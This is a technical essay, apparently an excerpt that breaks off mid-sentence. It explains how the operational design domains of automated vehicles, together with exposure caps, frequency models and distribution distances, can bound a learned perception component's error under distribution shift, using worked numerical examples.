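# Operational design domains as a basis for bounding distribution shift

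## What an operational design domain is and what a guarantee under changed conditions needs

An operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions in which the developers of an automated system intend it to work. The term originated in driving automation, where a manufacturer might restrict a system to motorways, to daylight or to speeds below some figure. Engineers now also use it for ships, trains and agricultural robots. The concept is based on the assumption that every such system has limits, and that the people who license, insure or ride in one should know those limits.

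Automated vehicles also contain learned components, such as pedestrian detectors, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of programming. The evidence that such a component works is statistical, a count of its errors on a set of test cases. Statisticians can extend such a result to data that differ somewhat from the test data, provided they have a bound on the difference. An ODD seems a natural source for this bound, since it already limits the conditions in which the system may operate. Whether it can provide one depends on what developers write into an ODD and what the statistical methods require.

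### The definition

Most later definitions follow *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International. It defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as things that must be present on the road or absent from it. One example in *J3016* is a feature designed to work only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a truck that collects parts at a seaport by day and carries them along one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. The safety standards ISO 21448 and UL 4600 use close variants of this definition.

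An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, which may differ from those it encounters. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, therefore defines two terms for the actual conditions. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where an operator will deploy the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. At Level 3 of SAE's scale of automation, a human takes over on request. A Level 4 vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, and a Level 5 vehicle would have an unlimited ODD.

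A learned component can receive some data from conditions that the ODD, on a quick reading, appears to exclude. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature continues for a while with the help of a digital map and the vehicle ahead, and this need not count as leaving the ODD. It prompts the driver to take over only if the lines stay obscured for longer. ISO likewise lets a manufacturer include a duration in a limit, for instance by permitting up to two minutes of heavy rain.

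### Writing a domain down

ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers what stays in place, such as road types, lane markings, junctions and surfaces. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The scheme closely resembles the earlier British specification PAS 1883. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) supplied units and suggested thresholds for that specification. It classes rain below 2.5 mm/h as light, rain from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h as moderate, and rain above 100 mm/h as a cloudburst. It defines day as an ambient illuminance above 2,000 lux, night as one below 1 lux, and low light as the range between them.

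A number with a unit can still be ambiguous. Khastgir requires a rainfall limit to include the period and area of measurement, because a one-minute average at a rain gauge and an average over a radar pixel several kilometres wide are different quantities. The rain that strikes the vehicle may be much heavier than either figure.

Under ISO's rules, a developer who permits a broad attribute permits everything beneath it, so the ODD for a system that can manage only light rain must state the 2.5 mm/h limit. Attributes can also depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir presents one sample domain as both a checklist and text, and only the text version can include the exception that motorways are excluded when it rains. A real ODD in the same document, for an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, allowed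 wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow, and operation by day or night.

For computers to use such limits, they must be written in a fixed grammar. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers and their suppliers, published version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD standard in April 2025, with formats that include spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text notation for named values. ASAM's earlier concept paper treats an ODD statement as a database query that returns true for every combination of values inside the ODD and false for every combination outside it. The paper also describes a global setting for attributes that an ODD does not mention, which are allowed in permissive mode and forbidden in restrictive mode.

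Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025) automated the check in *VeriODD*. Their tool translates YAML descriptions of the ODD and the current situation into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. In their example, a parking assistant needs a space longer than 12 metres on a curve, and may not operate where the surface has puddles or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. A 13-metre space on a curve meets the first requirement. But if it is on the shoulder and there is snow on the ground, the exclusion applies. The solver then reports that the formulas contradict each other, which means the situation is outside the ODD.

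The invented specification below, for a motorway function, is in much the same style but far shorter than a real one. Its rain and light thresholds are Khastgir's.

```
motorway_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: motorway
    region: mapped_area_A
    vehicle_speed: <= 110 km/h
    rain_rate: <= 7.6 mm/h
    snowfall: none
    illuminance: >= 1 lux

too_fast_in_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rain_rate: > 0 mm/h
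    vehicle_speed: > 80 km/h

motorway_function:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - motorway_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - too_fast_in_rain
```

An operating condition z is one setting of all the declared parameters, and S is the set of permitted settings. For a car on a motorway in the mapped area, driving at 75 km/h in 4 mm/h of rain with 900 lux of daylight is inside S, but driving at 95 km/h in the same rain is outside it. A lit motorway after dark can be inside S, but an unlit one on a moonless night is not. The specification has no entry for fog, so whether fog is permitted depends on whether the specification is permissive or restrictive.

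This specification doesn't include how often each z occurs. A condition's exposure is the share of encounters that fall under it, and two fleets can operate under the same S even if one meets rain daily and the other once a year. ASAM's working group saw a use for exposure, and its list of users includes a data scientist who wants to weight test results by how common each scenario is. But the group made probability an optional extension of the language and kept the in-or-out boundary at the core.

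### What a test result holds for

A detector's error rate depends on how often different cases occur. Suppose the detector receives a camera image x with correct answer y. Each pair (x, y) is a case, and the test cases come from some probability distribution P. The detector's error rate under P is the probability that it gets a case drawn from P wrong. Testers cannot observe that probability directly, so they estimate it as the fraction of test cases the detector gets wrong. If it gets 150 of 10,000 independently drawn cases wrong, the estimate is 1.5%, with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points.

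Suppose the detector fails on 1% of dry cases and 6% of rainy ones, and 90% of the test data is dry. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. If the operator then deploys the vehicles in a wet autumn, when half of all encounters are rainy, the rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%, even though the detector is unchanged and every encounter lies inside S. A larger test would not have revealed this risk, because testing on a million cases from P would only have given a more precise estimate of the 1.5% rate.

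Q is the distribution of the cases the component meets in deployment. A difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. The wet autumn changes how often the declared conditions occur, but a shift can also change the images without changing those frequencies, as dirt on a lens would. Either way, the test result is correct for P, and applying it to Q requires a further argument.

### Three ways to measure a shift

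That argument needs a measure of how far apart P and Q are. Three measures are in common use, and they can give very different results for the same change. A simple example records only whether each encounter is dry or rainy, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under P and 0.5 and 0.5 under Q.

Total variation is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |P(i) − Q(i)|

In this example, the total variation distance is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

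The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities, weighted by Q:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σᵢ Q(i) ln (Q(i) / P(i))

In the example this is 0.5 ln (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. One can read it as how much evidence, on average, each deployment observation adds that the data did not come from P. Exchanging P and Q gives 0.37, so the divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the strict sense.

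The Wasserstein distance treats probability as a pile of earth. It is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels:

W(P, Q) = min over π of Σᵢⱼ π(i, j) · d(i, j)

The plan π lists how much probability moves from each outcome i to each outcome j, and d(i, j) is the distance between them, which someone has to choose. If "dry" means 0 mm/h, "rainy" means 4 mm/h and d is the difference in rain rate, then 0.4 of the probability must move by 4 mm/h, so W = 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 mm/h.

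Two further changes show the differences. In the first, the testers never drove in rain, but half of the deployment is rainy. In the second, rain stays at 10% of encounters but falls at 5 mm/h instead of 4 mm/h.

| Change from test to deployment | TV | KL(Q ‖ P) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain rises from 10% to 50% of encounters | 0.4 | 0.51 | 1.6 mm/h |
| Rain rises from 0% to 50% | 0.5 | infinite | 2.0 mm/h |
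| Rain stays at 10%, rate rises from 4 to 5 mm/h | 0.1 | infinite | 0.1 mm/h |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if deployment contains anything to which the test distribution gave no probability, however rare or harmless. Total variation stays finite but doesn't depend on how close two conditions are, so 5 mm/h of rain counts as just as different from 4 mm/h as a blizzard would. Only the Wasserstein distance treats the slightly heavier rain as a small change, because there is an obvious distance d between rain rates. There is no obvious d between camera images. Slightly brightening a whole photograph can change its pixels more than adding a distant pedestrian does, although only the added pedestrian changes the correct answer for a pedestrian detector.

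### The form of a robust guarantee

Choose one of these measures, call it D, and choose a number r. The ambiguity set is the collection of all distributions Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r, and r is the ambiguity radius. A robust guarantee for a component f then has the form

error of f under Q ≤ b, for every Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r

The bound b covers the worst member of the set, so it is enough to know that Q lies within r.

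Under total variation, moving a share r of the probability can at worst turn that share of correct cases into errors, so b = (error under P) + r. In the wet autumn, assuming that dry and rainy images each look as they did in testing, r = 0.4 is large enough and b is 41.5%, while the true error rate was 3.5%. The bound is loose because the ambiguity set also contains deployments in which the detector misses every moved case, and r = 0.4 alone gives no reason to exclude them. A Kullback–Leibler radius does no better here. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.51 bounds total variation at about 0.5.

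With the Wasserstein distance, the bound depends on how steeply the loss (the penalty for each case) can change between nearby cases. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of d, the average loss under Q exceeds the average under P by at most L × r. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, shows that for losses made of straight-line pieces on an unbounded space, the worst-case average is exactly the ordinary average plus the radius times the steepest slope. The bound does not cover a plain count of errors, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 where the detector changes its answer. Analysts have to substitute a smoother penalty that is never smaller than the count.

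All of this mathematics takes r as given. The literature does have a standard recipe for r, but the recipe answers a different question. Testers never hold P itself, only N cases drawn from it, and Guo sets out the usual radius that makes up for this. Draw a ball around the observed sample, large enough that it contains the true P with probability at least 1 − β. For a large enough sample, and data without heavy tails, the radius is

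r = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2))

where m is the number of dimensions of the data and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on the tails of P. With two dimensions, halving the radius takes four times as many cases. With ten it takes 1,024 times as many, and a camera image has a dimension for every pixel.

A bigger problem than the slow rate is that the formula for the radius accounts only for sampling error. The radius shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the distance between test conditions and a wet autumn stays at 1.6 mm/h however many test cases anyone collects. By the triangle inequality, a ball around the sample is certain to contain Q if its radius is at least the sampling error plus the distance from P to Q.

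Other ways of choosing r have the same problem. Guo also lets a model predict the radius and then corrects the prediction using held-out past cases. In controlled experiments the calibration was reliable, but the learned radii were not always smaller and did not always lead to better decisions. The correction assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information, and a distribution shift violates that assumption.

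Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, treat the radius as a setting that the user tunes. They tested their method on scheduling power plants and staff. The robust version was more cautious than necessary when test and training data came from the same distribution, but it cut total costs by up to 76.5% compared with a conventional learned policy when the distributions differed. That is a good reason to use a positive radius. How large the radius should be depends on the size of the future shift, which the optimisation contains no information about.

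Anyone who wants to rely on a robust guarantee for the motorway function must justify, before deployment, the belief that D(Q, P) ≤ r. The ODD does not establish this bound by itself, but it is a useful starting point because developers have to write one anyway, its limits are numerical, and runtime monitors can check many of them while the vehicle drives. Membership in S is a property of a single condition z, whereas r limits the distance between two distributions of images and correct answers. For example, a fleet that met only moderate rain at 75 km/h would satisfy the specification above, yet its total variation from the test data would be 0.9 on the dry-or-rainy scale. Getting from S to r requires some knowledge of how often each z occurs and what images it produces. The question is how much of that knowledge the declared limits can supply and what must come from elsewhere.

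## From declared limits to a set of possible deployments

An ODD lists the conditions that may occur but not how often they do. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) treats the ODD as a high-level description in words and uses a different term, the ODD distribution, for the frequencies with which the described properties occur in the world. A developer can write the description, but the frequencies depend on the weather, the customers and the routes, and they can change without anyone editing the ODD.

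They matter because an error rate is a weighted average. Write q(z) for the exposure of condition z, and e(z) for the component's error rate under that condition alone. Then

error under Q = Σ q(z) · e(z), summed over every z in S

This formula treats e(z) as fixed, so it covers only between-condition shift, a change in how often the declared conditions occur. A within-condition shift, such as dirt on the lens, would change e(z). The distances below are therefore between distributions of conditions, which are much simpler than distributions of images.

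### What the limits alone permit

The deployments compatible with an ODD are all the distributions that put their whole probability inside S. In their review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann call such a collection a support-only ambiguity set, where a distribution's support is the set of outcomes it can produce. The collection has no centre or radius, and its definition does not involve the test distribution P. To get a radius r, one has to find the distance from P to the most distant member of the collection.

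Of the three measures, only the Wasserstein distance has a range that depends on the size of the domain. Its maximum is the diameter of the space, the largest distance between any two points in it (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*).

The limits do not help bound total variation. Suppose one operator runs the motorway function only on dry days and another runs it only on rainy nights. Both comply with S, but they share no conditions, so the total variation between them is 1. The maximum total variation from a given test mix is 1 minus the share of the least-tested condition. If testers took 5% of their cases on rainy nights, the total variation between the test mix and a deployment only on rainy nights is 0.95.

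The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the testers skipped any permitted condition that the deployment includes. If they skipped none, the divergence for the deployment of rainy nights is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 1.2 on the total variation, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

With the Wasserstein distance the limits do give a finite radius. One transport plan is always available, which is to match each deployment condition with a test condition drawn at random from P. Its cost is the average distance between the two. That average cannot be more than the figure for the deployment condition that lies farthest from the test conditions, so

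W(P, Q) ≤ max over z in S of Σ P(z′) · d(z, z′) ≤ diameter of S

A deployment consisting only of the farthest condition reaches the middle figure exactly. For example, the motorway specification limits rain rate to 7.6 mm/h. If we consider only rain rate, and the test data are 90% dry and 10% at 4 mm/h, the farthest permitted condition is 7.6 mm/h, and its average distance from the test conditions is 0.9 × 7.6 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 7.2 mm/h. The diameter is 7.6 mm/h, and the shift in the wet autumn was only 1.6 mm/h.

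To turn this radius into an error bound, suppose the detector's error rate rises linearly from 1% in the dry to 6% at 4 mm/h and 10.5% at 7.6 mm/h, a slope of 1.25 percentage points per mm/h. The Wasserstein bound is the test average plus the slope times the radius, 1.5% + 1.25 × 7.2 = 10.5%, which equals the error rate at 7.6 mm/h. The error rate under any condition can exceed the test average by at most the steepest slope times that condition's average distance from the test conditions, so a radius taken from the limits can never give a bound below the highest e(z) in the domain. If the error curve bends, the bound is usually higher than that maximum.

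It is simpler to skip the distance. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and a deployment made up wholly of the worst condition attains it:

worst error over all deployments inside S = max over z in S of e(z)

The declared limits alone can bound average error only by the error under the worst condition they allow. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the general result that, when distributions are restricted only by their support, protecting an average against all of them is the same problem as protecting against the worst single outcome.

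The worst-condition error needs no exposure figures, so it remains valid when the fleet moves to a wetter city. But it is pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every fleet always operated in its worst permitted condition.

The worst-condition error is also harder to measure than the formula suggests. S contains a continuum of rain rates and light levels, so testers estimate error rates for cells, which are combinations of parameter ranges such as "rain, night". Each cell's error rate is an average over the conditions inside it, so it changes if the rain in that cell gets heavier. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes dividing the cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples from one cell. The paper calls this a uniformity hypothesis and concedes that such a refinement can hardly be done systematically with realistic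 resources. The highest error rate over cells is therefore an estimate of the worst-condition error, and it may be too low.

### Scaling rain against darkness and place

With rain as the only parameter, millimetres per hour were an obvious unit of distance. But an ODD has dozens of parameters, and a Wasserstein distance needs a single distance function d that covers them all. To define d, someone has to decide, for example, how large a change in darkness counts as the same distance as a given change in rainfall.

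A vehicle's driving conditions could change from a clear noon at 100,000 lux to either a lit motorway at 1 lux or noon with 7.6 mm/h of rain.

| One unit of distance is | Noon to night | Dry to rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lux, or 1 mm/h | 99,999 | 7.6 |
| a factor of ten in light, or 1 mm/h | 5 | 7.6 |
| the full permitted range of either | 1 | 1 |

Rain counts for little on the first scale, is the larger change on the second, and equals the other change on the third. The specification gives no reason to prefer any of these scales. Place is harder to scale because it has no natural numerical value. Kilometres are a poor guide, since two junctions 200 metres apart may differ more for a pedestrian detector than two motorways in different countries. Setting the distance between any two mapped areas to 1 is only a convention.

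Multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change the bound, because the slope falls as the radius grows. Changing the scales relative to each other does change it, because the bound uses the single steepest slope for every parameter. Suppose all testing took place at clear noon, and error rises by 9.5 percentage points at the end of the permitted range for rain but by only 1 point at the end of the range for darkness. With each range scaled to 1, the steepest slope is 9.5, and a rainy night at both limits is 2 units away. The bound then allows for 19 extra points instead of the true 10.5, because it applies the slope for rain to darkness as well.

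An analyst could remove the excess by shrinking the darkness scale until one unit of darkness raises the error rate as much as one unit of rain does. But choosing that scale requires measuring the error rate across the domain, and those measurements already give the worst-condition error.

### Adding limits on exposure

Operators may not know next year's exact mix of conditions, but they usually know something about how often conditions occur and can often defend a claim such as "no more than 15% of encounters will be on rainy nights". Such claims shrink the set of possible deployments without requiring a measure of distance between distributions.

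Divide a domain into four cells, with the invented figures below. The average error rate on the test mix is 0.31%.

| Cell | Test share | Error rate | Exposure cap | Worst mix under the caps | Worst mix within total variation 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60% | 0.1% | none | 20% | 20% |
| Clear night | 25% | 0.4% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Rain day | 10% | 0.5% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Rain night | 5% | 2.0% | 15% | 15% | 45% |
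| **Average error** | **0.31%** | | | **0.605%** | **1.07%** |

To find the worst mix under the caps, fill the cell with the highest error rate up to its cap, then the next highest, until the shares add up to 100%. Rainy nights take 15%, rainy days 25% and clear nights 40%, which leaves 20% for clear days. The average is

0.15 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.605%

The total variation distance between this mix and the test mix is 0.40, because 40% of the encounters have moved from the clear-day cell to other cells. No other mix that the caps permit is farther from the test mix. The caps therefore justify an ambiguity radius of 0.40, which a robust guarantee can use.

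However, replacing the caps with the radius loosens the bound. A total variation ball of radius 0.40 over the four cells contains the mix in the last column, where all the displaced encounters move to the rainy-night cell and the error rate is 1.07%. The caps exclude that mix, but the radius does not, because it limits only how much probability moves and not which cells it moves to.

A Kullback–Leibler ball does slightly better. It needs a radius of 0.51 to contain every permitted mix, and its worst member has an error rate of 0.91%. The mix that sets this radius is all clear days, which is the safest permitted deployment.

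| What the analyst assumes about deployment | Highest average error |
|---|---|
| Same mix as the tests | 0.31% |
| Exposure caps on the cells | 0.605% |
| Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.51 over the cells | 0.91% |
| Total variation ball of radius 0.40 over the cells | 1.07% |
| Declared limits only | 2.0% |
| Total variation ball of radius 0.40 over all inputs | about 40% |

The last row is the general bound, test error plus r, which allows for the detector failing on every displaced case. The gap between 1.07% and 40% is due entirely to the assumption that the detector errs as often on rainy nights in deployment as it did on rainy nights in testing.

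Some caps deserve more scrutiny than others because they affect the worst average more. Raising the limit on rainy nights from 15% to 25% increases the worst average from 0.605% to 0.795%, while the same increase for clear nights raises it only to 0.635%. The caps also have to apply to the right cells. An operator who capped rain at 40% of encounters and night at 55%, but not their combination, would have to allow for rainy nights making up 40% of encounters, and the worst average would be 0.905%.

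*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) already builds exposure bounds into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its template bounds the probability of a crash caused by misperception. One step splits the probability of a dangerous run of missed detections by external conditions such as weather or crowding. Each condition gets an upper bound on the miss probability and both an upper and a lower bound on its exposure. The lower bounds cap the share of ordinary driving, which is whatever the special conditions leave over.

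The worked example is a system that must detect a stopped car ahead from LiDAR data, which are distances measured with laser pulses. The only special condition is a crowded scene, defined as more than ten objects within 40 metres. Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the test data, and the 99% confidence interval for the exposure was 2.7% to 4.3%, but they contributed 89% of the final bound.

The detector was no worse in crowds, missing the car ahead in 4.5% of crowded frames and 5.2% of the others. But there were only 67 crowded frames against 1,479 others, so the upper confidence limits were 11.0% and 6.7%. Because a crash in this scenario takes at least 14 missed frames, that difference compounded, and the bound for crowds was about 180 times the bound for ordinary scenes. The dominant term in the bound was therefore large because the sample was small, and more crowded test frames would have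 lowered it without any change to the detector. Salay and colleagues calculated the bounds for both kinds of scene by assuming that misses in successive frames are independent, which they say fails for unusual cars.

### Modelling how often conditions occur

Caps on four cells fit in a table, but twenty parameters with four ranges each give about a trillion cells, too many to cap individually. An analyst therefore needs a compact model that generates the exposures.

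Wiesbrock, of ITPower Solutions in Berlin, wants test results to refer to a definite environment. His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, sold to a customer who was promised 90% accuracy in Germany. Two testers each pick 1,000 pictures. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94%, while the other reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Both measured correctly, but they would reach opposite verdicts on whether the product meets the promise. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, and with that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%.

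His remedy is a "probabilistically extended ontology". The ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain, with their properties and the range of values each property can take. The list divides the domain into classes, and the extension assigns each class a probability.

The usual tool for this is a Bayesian network, a graph in which every variable carries a table of its probabilities for each combination of the variables it depends on. Wiesbrock considers such tables impossible to maintain for a real ODD, since splitting one range forces changes in many of them. His modellers supply two simpler kinds of information instead:

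- **Marginals**, which are the overall frequencies of each property taken singly, such as how often it rains in a year or how wind speeds are distributed.
- **Dependencies**, which are rules linking two properties. A rule can be logical (no snow when it is warm or hot) or a curve (temperature rises towards midday and falls again).

An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that reproduces all the marginals while staying as close as possible to the curve. For temperature and time of day, it minimises the average distance between the temperature and the value on the curve. This is the same optimal transport calculation that defines the Wasserstein distance. Real temperatures scatter around the curve, so the modeller can add noise with a single parameter, and the algorithm rescales the result until it matches the marginals again. It then computes the Bayesian network from the joint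 distribution.

The dependencies between conditions can substantially change the average error rate. In the test mix of the four-cell example, 30% of encounters are at night and 15% are in rain. Those marginals allow anywhere from 0% to 15% of encounters to be on rainy nights, and the average error rate rises from 0.25% to 0.43% across that range. If rain and darkness were independent, 4.5% of encounters would be on rainy nights and the average would be 0.30%. A modeller who has both marginals right but guesses the dependence between them can therefore misestimate the average by a large fraction.

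A model of this kind also gives a rule for when to stop testing. If testers draw cases at random from it, the number needed to estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d is

n ≥ (z / d)² · p

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating the 0.31% of the four-cell example to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 11,900 cases. For rarer failures the numbers become very large. Wiesbrock mentions a requirement that a train detect a person on the tracks with 99.9999% sensitivity. By a second formula in the same report, showing this for a system that is actually twice as good takes about 16 million independent cases, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. He notes that collecting labelled data on the scale that such criteria demand is very time-consuming, and recommends generating test cases in simulation.

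The stopping rule applies to the average under one modelled mix. About 600 of the 11,900 cases would be rainy nights, with some 12 errors among them, so the 2.0% error rate in that cell would be uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way. Estimating the worst-condition error, or a bound under exposure caps, requires testing the bad cells far more often than they occur.

Wiesbrock describes a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people at a hundredth of the allowed rate and dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate. With equal numbers of each, the average just about meets the requirement. He concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately, and his model can supply the distribution of all other conditions within one group. He therefore applies a worst-condition criterion to skin colour but still averages over rain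 and track type.

His large example is automatic train operation. A line belongs to a category (urban, regional, freight or high-speed) and has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Sections on high-speed lines tend to be longer and straighter, which the model expresses with a single dependency marked "linear". The model also includes signals, road crossings, stations, woods, weather and cars on the roads. The software samples random scenes from the model and turns them into simple simulations.

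This shows that one person can write down a fairly rich model and keep it readable, but it is little evidence that the exposures are right. Many of the frequencies are placeholders for data that a railway institute would provide, and several are uniform because nothing better was available. A research project used a rudimentary version to generate test cases for a railway object detector, and Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models gave more accurate results than a combinatorial choice of test cases. His next step is a thorough trial on a concrete AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods.

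A model like this yields one distribution, but a robust guarantee requires a set of distributions. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows how to build such a set from a model. The method starts with the test distribution and lets chosen parts of it vary by a limited amount. Earlier researchers had applied this idea to linear causal models. In the paper's running example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, and hospitals differ in how readily doctors order them. A parameter δ raises or lowers the log-odds of ordering a test (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of ordering one and the probability of not ordering one), while everything else stays fixed. The robustness set contains the distributions for all δ within some bound.

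The bound is essential because, without it, the worst case in their example is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They criticise ambiguity sets based on statistical distances because these can also include deployments that no one who knows the field would consider possible.

The method also applies to an ODD. Rain makes up 15% of the four-cell test mix. Letting its log-odds move by up to 1 in either direction allows any share from 6% to 32%, and the worst average error is 0.45%. If the log-odds of night may also move by up to 1, in both kinds of weather, the worst average error is 0.62%. This is close to the 0.605% under the caps, and the set takes only two numbers to describe. Experts can also judge these limits against experience. A meteorologist can dispute "rain in at most 32% of encounters" but has no such basis for disputing "a total variation of at most 0.40".

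To compute the error at a given δ, an analyst can reweight the existing test cases. At the worst corner of the example, each rainy-night case gets a weight of about 3.7. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and searching for the worst δ by reweighting is hard when there are many parameters. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function of δ, which existing algorithms can maximise efficiently, and derive a bound on the approximation error. On a classifier that predicts gender from photographs, their method found more damaging shifts than reweighting did, took far less time, and gave more reliable accuracy estimates. However, the approximation is for small shifts, and a move to a new climate may be too large for it.

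The method doesn't require a model of how images arise from conditions, but it assumes that this process stays the same, so within-condition shift is again outside its scope. Every distribution in the set also has the same support as the test distribution. If the testers never drove on a rainy night, no value of δ will give rainy nights any probability, even though the ODD permits them.

### Where exposure figures come from and how they go out of date

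Some exposures come from public records. Salay and colleagues suggest weather bureaus for rain, visibility and sunlight, and vehicle sales statistics for the colours and shapes of cars. Even an average is enough to cap an exposure. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average μ is at or above a level τ at most a fraction μ/τ of the time. A town with 800 mm of rain a year averages 0.09 mm/h over all hours, so the hourly rain rate can reach 2.5 mm/h in at most 3.7% of hours. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that this inequality is sharp. Some distribution with the same average attains it, so lowering the cap requires more information about the rain.

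However, the proportion of hours with rain can differ from the proportion of a fleet's encounters that happen in rain. If more people order rides when it is wet, the fleet's exposure to rain will be higher than the town's. The vehicle's design also affects exposure. Salay and colleagues note that a system with a detector known to be weak on busy roads might avoid those roads, which would reduce its exposure to them. An operator can therefore use a weather record as a starting point for a cap on exposure, but still has to account for when and where the vehicles drive.

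Fleet logs avoid this problem because they record the driving itself. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu et al., 2025) describes an NVIDIA collection of more than 8,000 hours and 400,000 km of driving from over ten countries.

| Attribute | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| Road type | 52% urban, 36% motorway, 8% residential, 4% rural |
| Light | 84% day, 9% night, 7% twilight |
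| Road surface | 70% dry, 25% wet, 5% snow or ice |

These figures are marginals, so anywhere from 0% to 9% of the driving could be at night on a wet road. They are also averages over many countries, and a robotaxi service that runs around the clock in one city will have a very different share of night driving. Naumann and colleagues deliberately gave their training, validation and test data nearly the same mix, following real-world driving data. That is sensible for studying how performance improves with more data, but their test scores therefore contain almost no between-condition shift, and an operator with a different mix would have to reweight them.

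Exposures also go out of date without any change to the ODD. Seasons are the most predictable cause. Glasgow has about seven hours of daylight in late December, so roughly 70% of a round-the-clock service would run in the dark. If 30% of encounters were also in rain, independently of the light, clear nights would make up 49% of encounters and rainy nights 21%, so the four-cell detector's error rate for that period would be 0.68%, above the 0.605% bound implied by the caps. Caps that hold over a whole year can fail for weeks at a time, so an exposure bound needs a stated period, just as a rainfall limit does. A new contract for night-time airport journeys could have the same effect in any month.

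An insurer or regulator who relies on public figures can't yet calculate a crash rate for a new city, let alone an exposure for each cell. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) studies how to price insurance for moves into new cities, using public data on the robotaxi company Waymo. The study uses data from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, where Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. It leaves out Atlanta and several other cities where crash reports existed. It treats Miami as a prospective city because Miami had crash reports for only part of the period and no stable mileage figure to divide them by. The study measures exposure in total miles, which is much coarser than the share of encounters on rainy nights. Waymo itself presumably has detailed logs.

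Logs from the new city will fill the gap more slowly than their size suggests. A hundred vehicles may collect a million encounters in their first month, but all of them share the same thirty days of weather, so the sample size for estimating how often it rains is closer to thirty than to a million. An operator can avoid the wait by enforcing the caps instead of forecasting exposure, for instance by recalling vehicles once rainy nights reach 15% of the month's encounters. Without such a rule, the defensible figure for the first months in the new city is the worst-condition error, which is 2.0% in the four-cell example.

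## From operating conditions to sensor data

The 0.605% bound for the four-cell detector assumes that images from rainy nights in deployment resemble those from rainy nights in the tests. Declared parameters can't guarantee this, because the detector receives pixels or laser returns rather than the parameters themselves, and 4 mm/h of rain can produce many different images, depending on the drops, the lens and the headlights.

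Abrecht and colleagues separate the operational design domain (ODD) distribution from the sensor data distribution, which covers what a given sensor records when the world has given properties. A camera and a LiDAR on the same car share an ODD distribution but have different sensor data distributions. As a sensor ages, its data changes while the ODD distribution stays the same. Exposure caps limit only the ODD distribution, but the ambiguity radius must also cover changes in the sensor data.

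### A bound in two parts

Let p(z) and q(z) be the exposures of condition z in testing and in deployment. Let P_z be the distribution of cases (sensor data with correct answers) that the tests contain under condition z, and Q_z the distribution that deployment contains under the same condition. Then

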